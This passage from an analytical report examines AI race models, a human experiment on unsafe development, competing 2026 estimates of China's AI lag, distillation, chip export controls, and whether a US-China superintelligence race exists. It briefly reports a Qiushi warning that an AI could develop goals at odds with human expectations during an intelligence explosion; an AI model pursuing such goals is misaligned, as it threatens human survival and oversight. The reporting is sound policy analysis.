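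The article also gives a formula for the value of μ above which revealing capabilities raises the risk in a perfectly decisive race. For an enmity of 0.9, the formula gives 2.84, which is hard to reconcile with the simulation. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* put the crossover at about 1.44, where the risk is about 49.5 per cent with or without knowledge of the rival.

Governments also have to estimate how decisive a race is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed and the project looked like a matter of engineering. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this made the race more decisive and encouraged the United States to spend more and worry less about safety. They warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could have the same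 effect. A government could take needless risks because it overestimated the value of speed, even if it was right about its rival.

### Does the model fit the missile gap?

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of a race in which capabilities were secret and one side believed it was far behind. They argue that this belief led the United States to build missiles quickly, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. They contrast this with the space race, in which openness encouraged competition. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, and the United States, which was close behind, launched its own satellite four months later.

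The comparison is less clear because Sputnik also helped to start the missile gap scare. The missile gap doesn't quite match the model either, because the model assumes that a state that can't see its rival's capability still knows the true odds of each possible value. The US Air Force had the wrong odds, because it was confident that the Soviets had a large force that did not exist.

The model captures how Khrushchev's bluff backfired, since a state that thinks it is behind cuts more corners. But it can't explain why Robert McNamara planned 1,000 Minuteman missiles after he stopped believing in the gap. Each state in the model makes one choice about safety and the race then ends, so a government never gets to learn that it was wrong and decide whether to stop.

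The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing state may have its own dangerous tests, laboratories or AI systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser affects overall safety, the more dangerous the race becomes. In a perfectly decisive race between two states that know nothing about capabilities, with an enmity of 0.8 and μ at 1, the risk is 37.5 per cent if only the winner's precautions count and 62.5 per cent if both states' precautions count equally. The risk is higher in the second case because each state's caution still slows it by the full amount but provides only half of the overall safety.

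### Laggards who can wait

A state that is behind can wait until it understands a technology better, or use an immature version and hope to win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks.

They find that the danger depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is closer to the leader will gamble, but if it catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble to compete.

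As a simplified example with the same scores as before, suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys an immature system, it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 70 per cent chance of losing. With an enmity of 0.8, waiting scores 0.2 and deploying scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.24, so the laggard deploys. If its chance of winning were only 4 per cent, deploying would score 0.192 and it would wait. It would also wait if its chance of winning were 10 per cent but its enmity were 0.3, since waiting would score 0.7 and deploying 0.59.

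This differs from the basic model, in which a smaller gap always makes the leader take more risk. Stafford and colleagues give the laggard time to learn, so a state that has caught up may be able to compete with a version it understands better. In both models a very weak laggard poses little threat, but they differ on whether the leader should worry more about a rival that is level or one that is a little behind. To settle this, the leader needs to know not just the size of the gap but also whether the laggard has something it could deploy now and how badly it wants to avoid losing.

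In this model, safety research can also leave the total risk unchanged or even increase it. If a technology is so risky that neither side uses it, making it somewhat safer may persuade them to deploy it.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider whether rivals could avoid a race through a deal. The leader would share some of its technical discoveries, and the laggard would agree not to pursue a particular kind of technology. Such a deal can hold without outside enforcement because each side benefits from keeping it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, however, whether the deal works depends on the size of the leader's lead. Rivals who misjudge that lead could miss a workable deal or sign one that will not last.

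### Danger without a mistake

Accurate beliefs don't make a race safe. In the worked example, two teams that correctly believe they are 0.2 apart face a 75 per cent risk of disaster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) about companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and the AGI it produces is more dangerous. If the market is large enough, companies race even though achieving AGI would on average leave them worse off.

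In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) show how careless behaviour can spread even if nobody calculates the best strategy. Developers in their model tend to imitate whoever is doing better. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start carefully and then copy their rival's last move. A careless developer works faster but may lose all its gains in a setback.

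Suppose careless developers are one and a half times as fast as careful ones, and a large prize is close. If everyone is careless, they get the prize one and a half times as quickly, which is worthwhile only if the risk of a setback is below about 33 per cent. But a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one, so carelessness spreads whenever the risk is below about 78 per cent. When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but imitation leads them to be careless.

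If the prize is far away, however, developers earn more from the many steps along the way than from finishing first, and careful strategies do better. A false belief that the race is nearly over could therefore encourage carelessness, much as the Gaither Report's year of maximum danger left little time to check the missile estimates. Han and colleagues also conclude that regulation helps only under some conditions and can do harm when the risk is low and speed brings large benefits.

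### An experiment on falling behind

All these results describe what players with given preferences would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people actually behave in such a race. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

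In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all the points earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

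These maximums greatly affected players' expected scores. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would tie with 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 points with a 10 per cent maximum, 27 with a 60 per cent maximum and 7 with a 90 per cent maximum.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time with both the 60 per cent maximum and the 90 per cent one, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Safe more often with the higher maximum. A player's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict behaviour either.

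Players in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This differed from the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. The researchers added this group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference was not statistically significant in the analyses that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

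The rival's last choice was a better guide to what a player would do. In the fullest analysis, among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were at an average position in the race, those who had just seen the rival choose Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing it too. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. In the same analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first choice of the race. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. In the simpler analyses, which estimated a single effect of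 position for everyone, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was not significant.

Fernández Domingos and Han say that their figures show associations, not causes. Causes are hard to establish partly because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so position in the race results from earlier choices and may also influence later ones. The two researchers looked for the effects of position and of the rival's behaviour only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm both.

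The setting was also much simpler than a real race. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the basic race model is equally bad for every team. The players were individuals competing for a few pounds, not governments or companies with advisers and something to lose. Most importantly for the question of false alarms, each player could always see the other's choices and true position. If people react strongly to a rival who cuts corners, a false report of corner-cutting might provoke the same reaction, but the experiment did not test this. Researchers would have to give some players a wrong estimate of their rival's position and later correct it. The correction would also show whether players who had started to take risks would stop.

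## How far Chinese AI is behind, and why estimates differ

Players in the experiment on falling behind could see exactly how far ahead their rival was, but governments and AI companies have to estimate the gap. Chinese developers make this easier than Khrushchev did, because they publish many of their best models as open weights. Anyone can download the numbers that determine such a model's behaviour and run it, so American officials can test these models themselves. Even so, estimates of China's lag published in 2026 ranged from two months to a year.

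Most estimates give a capability lag, the number of months since the leader first had a model as capable as the follower's current best. Others give a percentage gap between test scores, which often sounds much smaller.

### The estimates of 2026

The most detailed tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. On 1 May CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier, since it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the June model from the Beijing company Z.ai was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tests alone, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model released four months before it.

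Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, had found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models as of March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 15 per cent early in the year, 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. In March, Bloomberg's gap was still at least three times as large as Stanford's.

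Researchers' broader judgements differed. An April article for Brookings said that China's best models lagged by "several months or more". A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the lag at 3 to 12 months, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). Zhang Yaqin, an AI researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that the lag was two to three months.

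The nine-month gap that appeared in headlines in November was a forecast. In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers put the current gap at about three to six months, and thought it could widen to nine if Chinese developers completely lost the ability to train on the output of American models. This account comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*.

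| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford AI Index | 2.7% |
| April | Brookings | Several months or more |
| May | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 9% |
| July | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills |
| By September | Center for a New American Security | 3–12 months |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3% |
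| October | Zhang Yaqin | 2–3 months |
| October | DeepSeek researchers | 3–6 months, or 9 without American output |

### How 3 per cent can be many months

CAISI estimated an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each task. It assumed that the chance of a model solving a task is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))), which is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability is greater. It then calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. It gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

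CAISI then expressed ability in points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by nine. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If the weaker model solves a task 90 per cent of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent. The same lead adds 40 percentage points on the harder task and fewer than 9 on the easier one.

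V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's real lead over V4 Pro was slightly larger than in this example. The percentages of tasks the three models solved show how much the apparent gap depends on the test.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contests (average of three) | 96% | 94% | 98% |
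| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro scored 2 percentage points below GPT-5.5 on the mathematics contests and 34 points below it on PortBench. The contests had become too easy to separate the models, so a ranking that includes many such tests will show a small gap even when the models are far apart on harder work.

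A percentage gap between ratings is even harder to interpret, because the zero point on most rating scales is arbitrary. V4 Pro's rating of 800 is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 20 per cent without any change in the models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, and the same gap in scores can be expressed as a small percentage or as a lag of months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, gives scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a model released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The gap is 5 points, or 3 per cent. Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles the index, found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, a 5-point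 gain takes a little over four months.

Converting points into months is imprecise because the best models improve in jumps. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right if a leading company had recently released a much better model. A follower that is 8 points behind is only four months behind if the leader gained those points in the last four months.

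Each month of lag also matters more when progress is fast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, notes that the length of the software tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every four months. An eight-month lag would then be two doublings, so if the follower's best model could handle a four-hour task, the leader's could handle a sixteen-hour one.

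### Are CAISI's tests fair?

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's figures for mathematics and science questions are largely similar. Most of the difference comes from the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro was 14 to 17 percentage points behind Opus 4.6.

Outsiders cannot fully check two of those three tests. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC Prize Foundation withholds the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used. An American government office could unintentionally choose tests that suit American models, and outsiders could not rerun these two to find out. CAISI also weighted subjects equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in its table, apparently counted for as much as the three mathematics contests together.

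CAISI's main defence is that it committed to all the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. Keeping some of the benchmarks private also prevents developers from training models on them. The hacking puzzles are public, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on them from only a sample.

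These answers deal with cheating and careless testing better than with the choice of which skills to test. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. GPT-5.5 came out about eight months after GPT-5, and if GPT-5's score was close to V4 Pro's, OpenAI gained about 460 points in that time. At that rate, 28 points is about two weeks of progress. But if V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's chosen tests suggested, its lag would have been two months instead of eight. The choice of tests can therefore change the estimated lag by six months, and the published margin of error doesn't account for that choice.

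The July result has the same problem, because CAISI's table of results for GLM-5.2 had no abstract reasoning test. The drop from eight months to six may therefore come partly from the change in subjects tested. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, slightly below V4 Pro. Z.ai had described its model as lying between two later Anthropic models on coding, and The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the model had reached fourth place in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

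Evaluators can also underestimate a foreign model by using it badly. For the mathematics contests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

### What the scores leave out

CAISI's May comparison covered publicly released models, but developers sometimes have better ones. Anthropic at first offered its Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. When CAISI included Mythos Preview in July, it scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Leaving out such a model makes China look closer to the American frontier than it is. Leaving out better unreleased Chinese models would have the opposite effect.

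A model's score on a public benchmark can rise faster than its ability if its developer trains it on similar tasks, or if the benchmark's own tasks end up in the training data. If this happens more with Chinese models than with American ones, public scores make Chinese AI look less far behind than it is. V4 Pro's weaker results on private tests fit this explanation, but the results would look the same if DeepSeek had not tried to make the model good at the tasks in those tests.

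The resulting estimates can differ by months even for a single model, such as Kimi K3. Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world for intelligence shortly after its release. Scaling01 points out that Claude Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7 days before, so benchmark results that put K3 level with them would imply a lag of weeks. The Epoch index implies a lag of about four months.

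Chinese models compared much less favourably in cyber tests. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American officials set models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28 or 29. On ExploitBench, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target in 41 attempts, while the best American models averaged 20 successes. The two institutes called these results preliminary and tested only cyber skills, so the results can't establish how far behind Chinese AI is overall.

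The Decoder, a German technology news site, suggests that K3's weakness might be explained by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation can pass on particular skills, but not everything a leading model can do. A distilled model may therefore do well on the skills its developers copied and worse on others, so a narrow set of tests will make it look stronger than it is.

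When a distilled model has learned a skill, however, the skill is real and should count in measuring today's gap. The error is to treat the test score as a measure of what Chinese developers could do alone. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate capabilities that come from Chinese talent, data and chips from those that depend on the United States. They draw this distinction to ask what would happen if American companies slowed down, but any forecast of the gap needs it too.

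Nobody has measured how much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much" of it did. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

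The volume of copying does not show how much it helped Chinese companies catch up. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and they cover different periods. Even if they are accurate, the company with the most exchanges did not clearly have the best model. SCSP warns that the narrowing of the gap does not show what caused it.

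Estimates of Chinese AI can also go wrong by miscounting chips. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, but CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how they have also smuggled chips and remotely used hardware in other countries. Parekh writes that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these were vital for training Kimi K3. An analyst who counted only the chips legally sold in China would have underestimated what Moonshot could build. Testing K3 avoids this error, because its scores reflect all the computing power that went into it. But anyone who uses those scores to forecast the next model assumes that the same chips will still be available.

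### The lag today and the lag next year

That assumption became doubtful in November. From 19 November, a US rule required data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries to have a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing centres had 90 days to get one. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic had also begun to act much more aggressively against distillation. Chinese researchers say the two companies' newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in the text.

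The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes the first effects. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but was still training it, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies, which have a reason to stress the damage if they want the rule relaxed.

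Slower releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If American models improve steadily, a company whose new model is four months behind at release will be ten months behind just before its next release six months later. With a year between releases, it would be sixteen months behind. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, because several companies release models at different times.

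New American chips could widen the gap further. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Parekh compares total supply, which also depends on how many chips each company makes, and says Nvidia's chips provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's in 2026.

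A 17-fold advantage in chips does not mean a 17-fold advantage in models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, but tests did not show a tenfold gap between their models. Developers with less computing power try to use it more efficiently. On 23 November, for example, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The company said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

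Chips also take time to affect results. A company has to install them, run experiments, and train and test a model, so the scores of late 2026 partly reflect chips that Chinese companies were using months before the new rule. A small lag now is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions have failed, and a forecast of a nine-month lag is not evidence that the lag is already that long. DeepSeek's researchers were well placed to judge how much their own work depended on distillation, but they had to guess how fast the Americans would move.

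### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, observers had already confused the current gap with the future one. On the 20th, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) describes how the laboratory, little known in the West, became a global sensation. Within a week, its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT and American technology shares had fallen sharply. Many people inferred that China had caught up. Some also concluded that export controls had failed, or that Chinese engineers no longer needed large amounts of computing power.

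The evidence for a small gap was good. R1 scored about 139 on the Epoch index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 in September 2024 and its o1 had scored 143 in December, so American models had passed R1's level one to four months before DeepSeek reached it. But R1 was stronger at some tasks than others. In a comparison that CAISI (2025) published in December 2025, R1 scored 87.5 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, while GPT-5, a much newer model, scored 89.8. On a set of hacking tasks, R1 scored 17 per cent and GPT-5 scored 74. A comparison of the two models on knowledge alone could have missed most of OpenAI's progress since R1 came out.

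R1 was weaker evidence about export controls than many people thought. Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips, the A800 and H800, to meet the first American limits, and could legally sell them to China until October 2023. Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist, told Congress in 2025 that Nvidia's sales to China in the preceding year had exceeded $9 billion. DeepSeek could therefore have bought powerful chips legally, so R1 did not test the stricter limits that followed. DeepSeek's account of its hardware was not fully reliable either. Allen pointed out that if the company had also used H100s, which were never legal to sell in China, saying so would have meant confessing to a crime under American law.

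The claim about efficiency had some support, since R1 came close to OpenAI's models on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation. But the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time for everyone, and a follower benefits from knowing what has worked. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that neither DeepSeek's models nor Moonshot's Kimi K2 gave strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency.

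Before R1, the more common error was to underestimate China. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects confident predictions from people concerned about AI risk, one of whom wrote that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" to compete on artificial general intelligence. Zhang has said that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged. But Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed on its index by seven months on average since the start of 2023, and by 14 months at most.

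R1 corrected that underestimate, but people who expected the gap to keep closing made the opposite mistake. By November 2025 the gap on the index had grown from about 3 points to about 9, or nearly eight months of progress at the usual pace. In September CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in both performance and cost, and in December it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model from the summer. As with the Bison bombers, the initial observation was more accurate than the growth forecasts based on it.

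Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, published a more cautious assessment in May 2025. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* put Chinese models three to six months behind. The company expected them to do better than American models at times and in some fields, but thought China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030. The gap then widened to about 9 points in late 2025, but was back to 5 when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

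## Whether the AI race is being misread

China has a large and capable AI industry, but it may not have a state programme to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Test scores can't show whether such a programme exists, because a government would pay for good models whether it wanted better factories or world dominance.

### Official plans and spending

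Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve the whole economy and were not aiming at AGI. The 2017 national AI plan and the later "AI Plus" initiative promote the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. The latest Five-Year Plan prioritizes robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes officials who want AI used at every level of the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer.

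The spending figures fit this account. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 36 times as much. This compares four American companies with one Chinese company, but Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

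However, low spending is weak evidence of low ambition. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and practical uses partly to a shortage of advanced chips and capital. A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy the chips might spend about as much as China does and publish similar plans.

China does have a crash programme to make its chip industry self-sufficient, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) within one or two years. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Factory robots and superintelligence would both need these chips, so the programme increases China's capacity to build either but doesn't show what it has decided to build.

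Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for defence and attack. That is a good reason to watch them, but they can want better drones and hacking tools without planning to build superintelligence.

### What Chinese companies and the Party journal say

Some Chinese developers do aim higher. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. By November their leaders were discussing it openly, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Z.ai (also called Zhipu) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very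 plain idea".

The post's author has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. This is one observer's impression, and it could soon be out of date, because a company that automates its own research may get further than it planned.

American and Chinese companies can both pursue AGI without a state programme behind them, so a company's ambition to build it does not prove that its government has decided to do so. The Chinese government could, however, redirect its companies more easily than the American government could.

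In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The warning is evidence against the idea that only Americans are preoccupied with superintelligence. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Officials who believed the warning might want to slow AI development, or might want China to reach the dangerous stage first to control it.

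The public evidence therefore supports the claim that several Chinese companies are racing to catch up. There is little public evidence that the Chinese state has a crash programme for superintelligence, though it could have a secret one.

### The case against the race

Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has even allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising if the two countries were in a race.

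In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that "race" is the wrong word because AI has no finish line, and because a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors speed up too. For example, OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model, four months later.

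They accept that some technological leads last. For decades, Western countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI research spreads more easily, through published papers, public access to models, and researchers who change jobs.

This is a good argument against expecting a permanent American victory. It is weaker evidence about whether China is trying to win, since a country can race hard for a lead that turns out to be temporary.

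### The case against doubting it

Some people think doubting the race is more dangerous than believing in it because of what could happen if the doubters were wrong. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months could grow into military superiority before outsiders understood what had happened. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues call that fear reasonable. Vice President Vance has warned that if the United States paused, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

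On this view, evidence about China's present aims is not very reassuring. The government could change its aims in a week, and could then use the chips, engineers and models it had gathered for its factories for something else. The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows that a state can keep a very large project secret while publicly promising not to have one.

Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement would probably run into diminishing returns, and that chips, factories and electricity would limit it. If so, a follower could catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. Nobody can yet say who is right. The dispute is partly about how decisive a lead would be, which is a separate question from what China intends.

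In the stag hunt, the danger of the technology itself affects whether a government should build. The scores used earlier treat holding back while the rival builds as a catastrophe, scored at −5. If building is safe, as that calculation assumed, a government should build if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that its rival will. Now suppose that whenever a government builds, there is a one-in-five chance of a disaster, also scored at −5. Building alone is then worth 0.8 × 3 − 1, or 1.4, and building alongside the rival is worth 0.8 × 2 − 1, or 0.6. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, building is worth 0.6 + 0.8*p* and holding back is still worth 9*p* − 5. Holding back is now better whenever *p* is above about 68 per cent, whereas before *p* had to be above 87.5 per cent.

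The government should therefore build only if it sees nearly a one-in-three chance of a rival programme, rather than one in eight. Someone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous needs stronger evidence of a Chinese programme before racing than someone who thinks it is safe. The scores are invented, but the threshold rises for any disaster worse than losing the race to build safely.

### American aims seen from Beijing

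What Chinese officials believe about American aims is harder to document than what American officials say about China's. The best evidence is the Chinese government's behaviour. Chan describes how two sets of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then in 2022 and 2023, shocked the Party and the state into making chip self-sufficiency a priority. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 per cent. Officials who expected the United States to relent would have had less reason to pay for self-sufficiency.

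They could also read American documents. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, declares a race for "global dominance". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

A Chinese analyst who took these documents at face value might overestimate the United States. The commission can only make recommendations, the American companies compete with one another, and the government that wrote about dominance also approved chip sales to China. Chinese officials might see a single national plan where there are several disconnected ones, much as Americans might see a single plan in China.

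The two governments have at least begun to talk. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short account of the meeting adds few details.

### Who gains from a strong rival

Developers and their lobbyists have the best-documented interest in the claim that China is racing. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements supporting the ban, which warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz argued for beating China by out-innovating it rather than burdening developers with European-style rules. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

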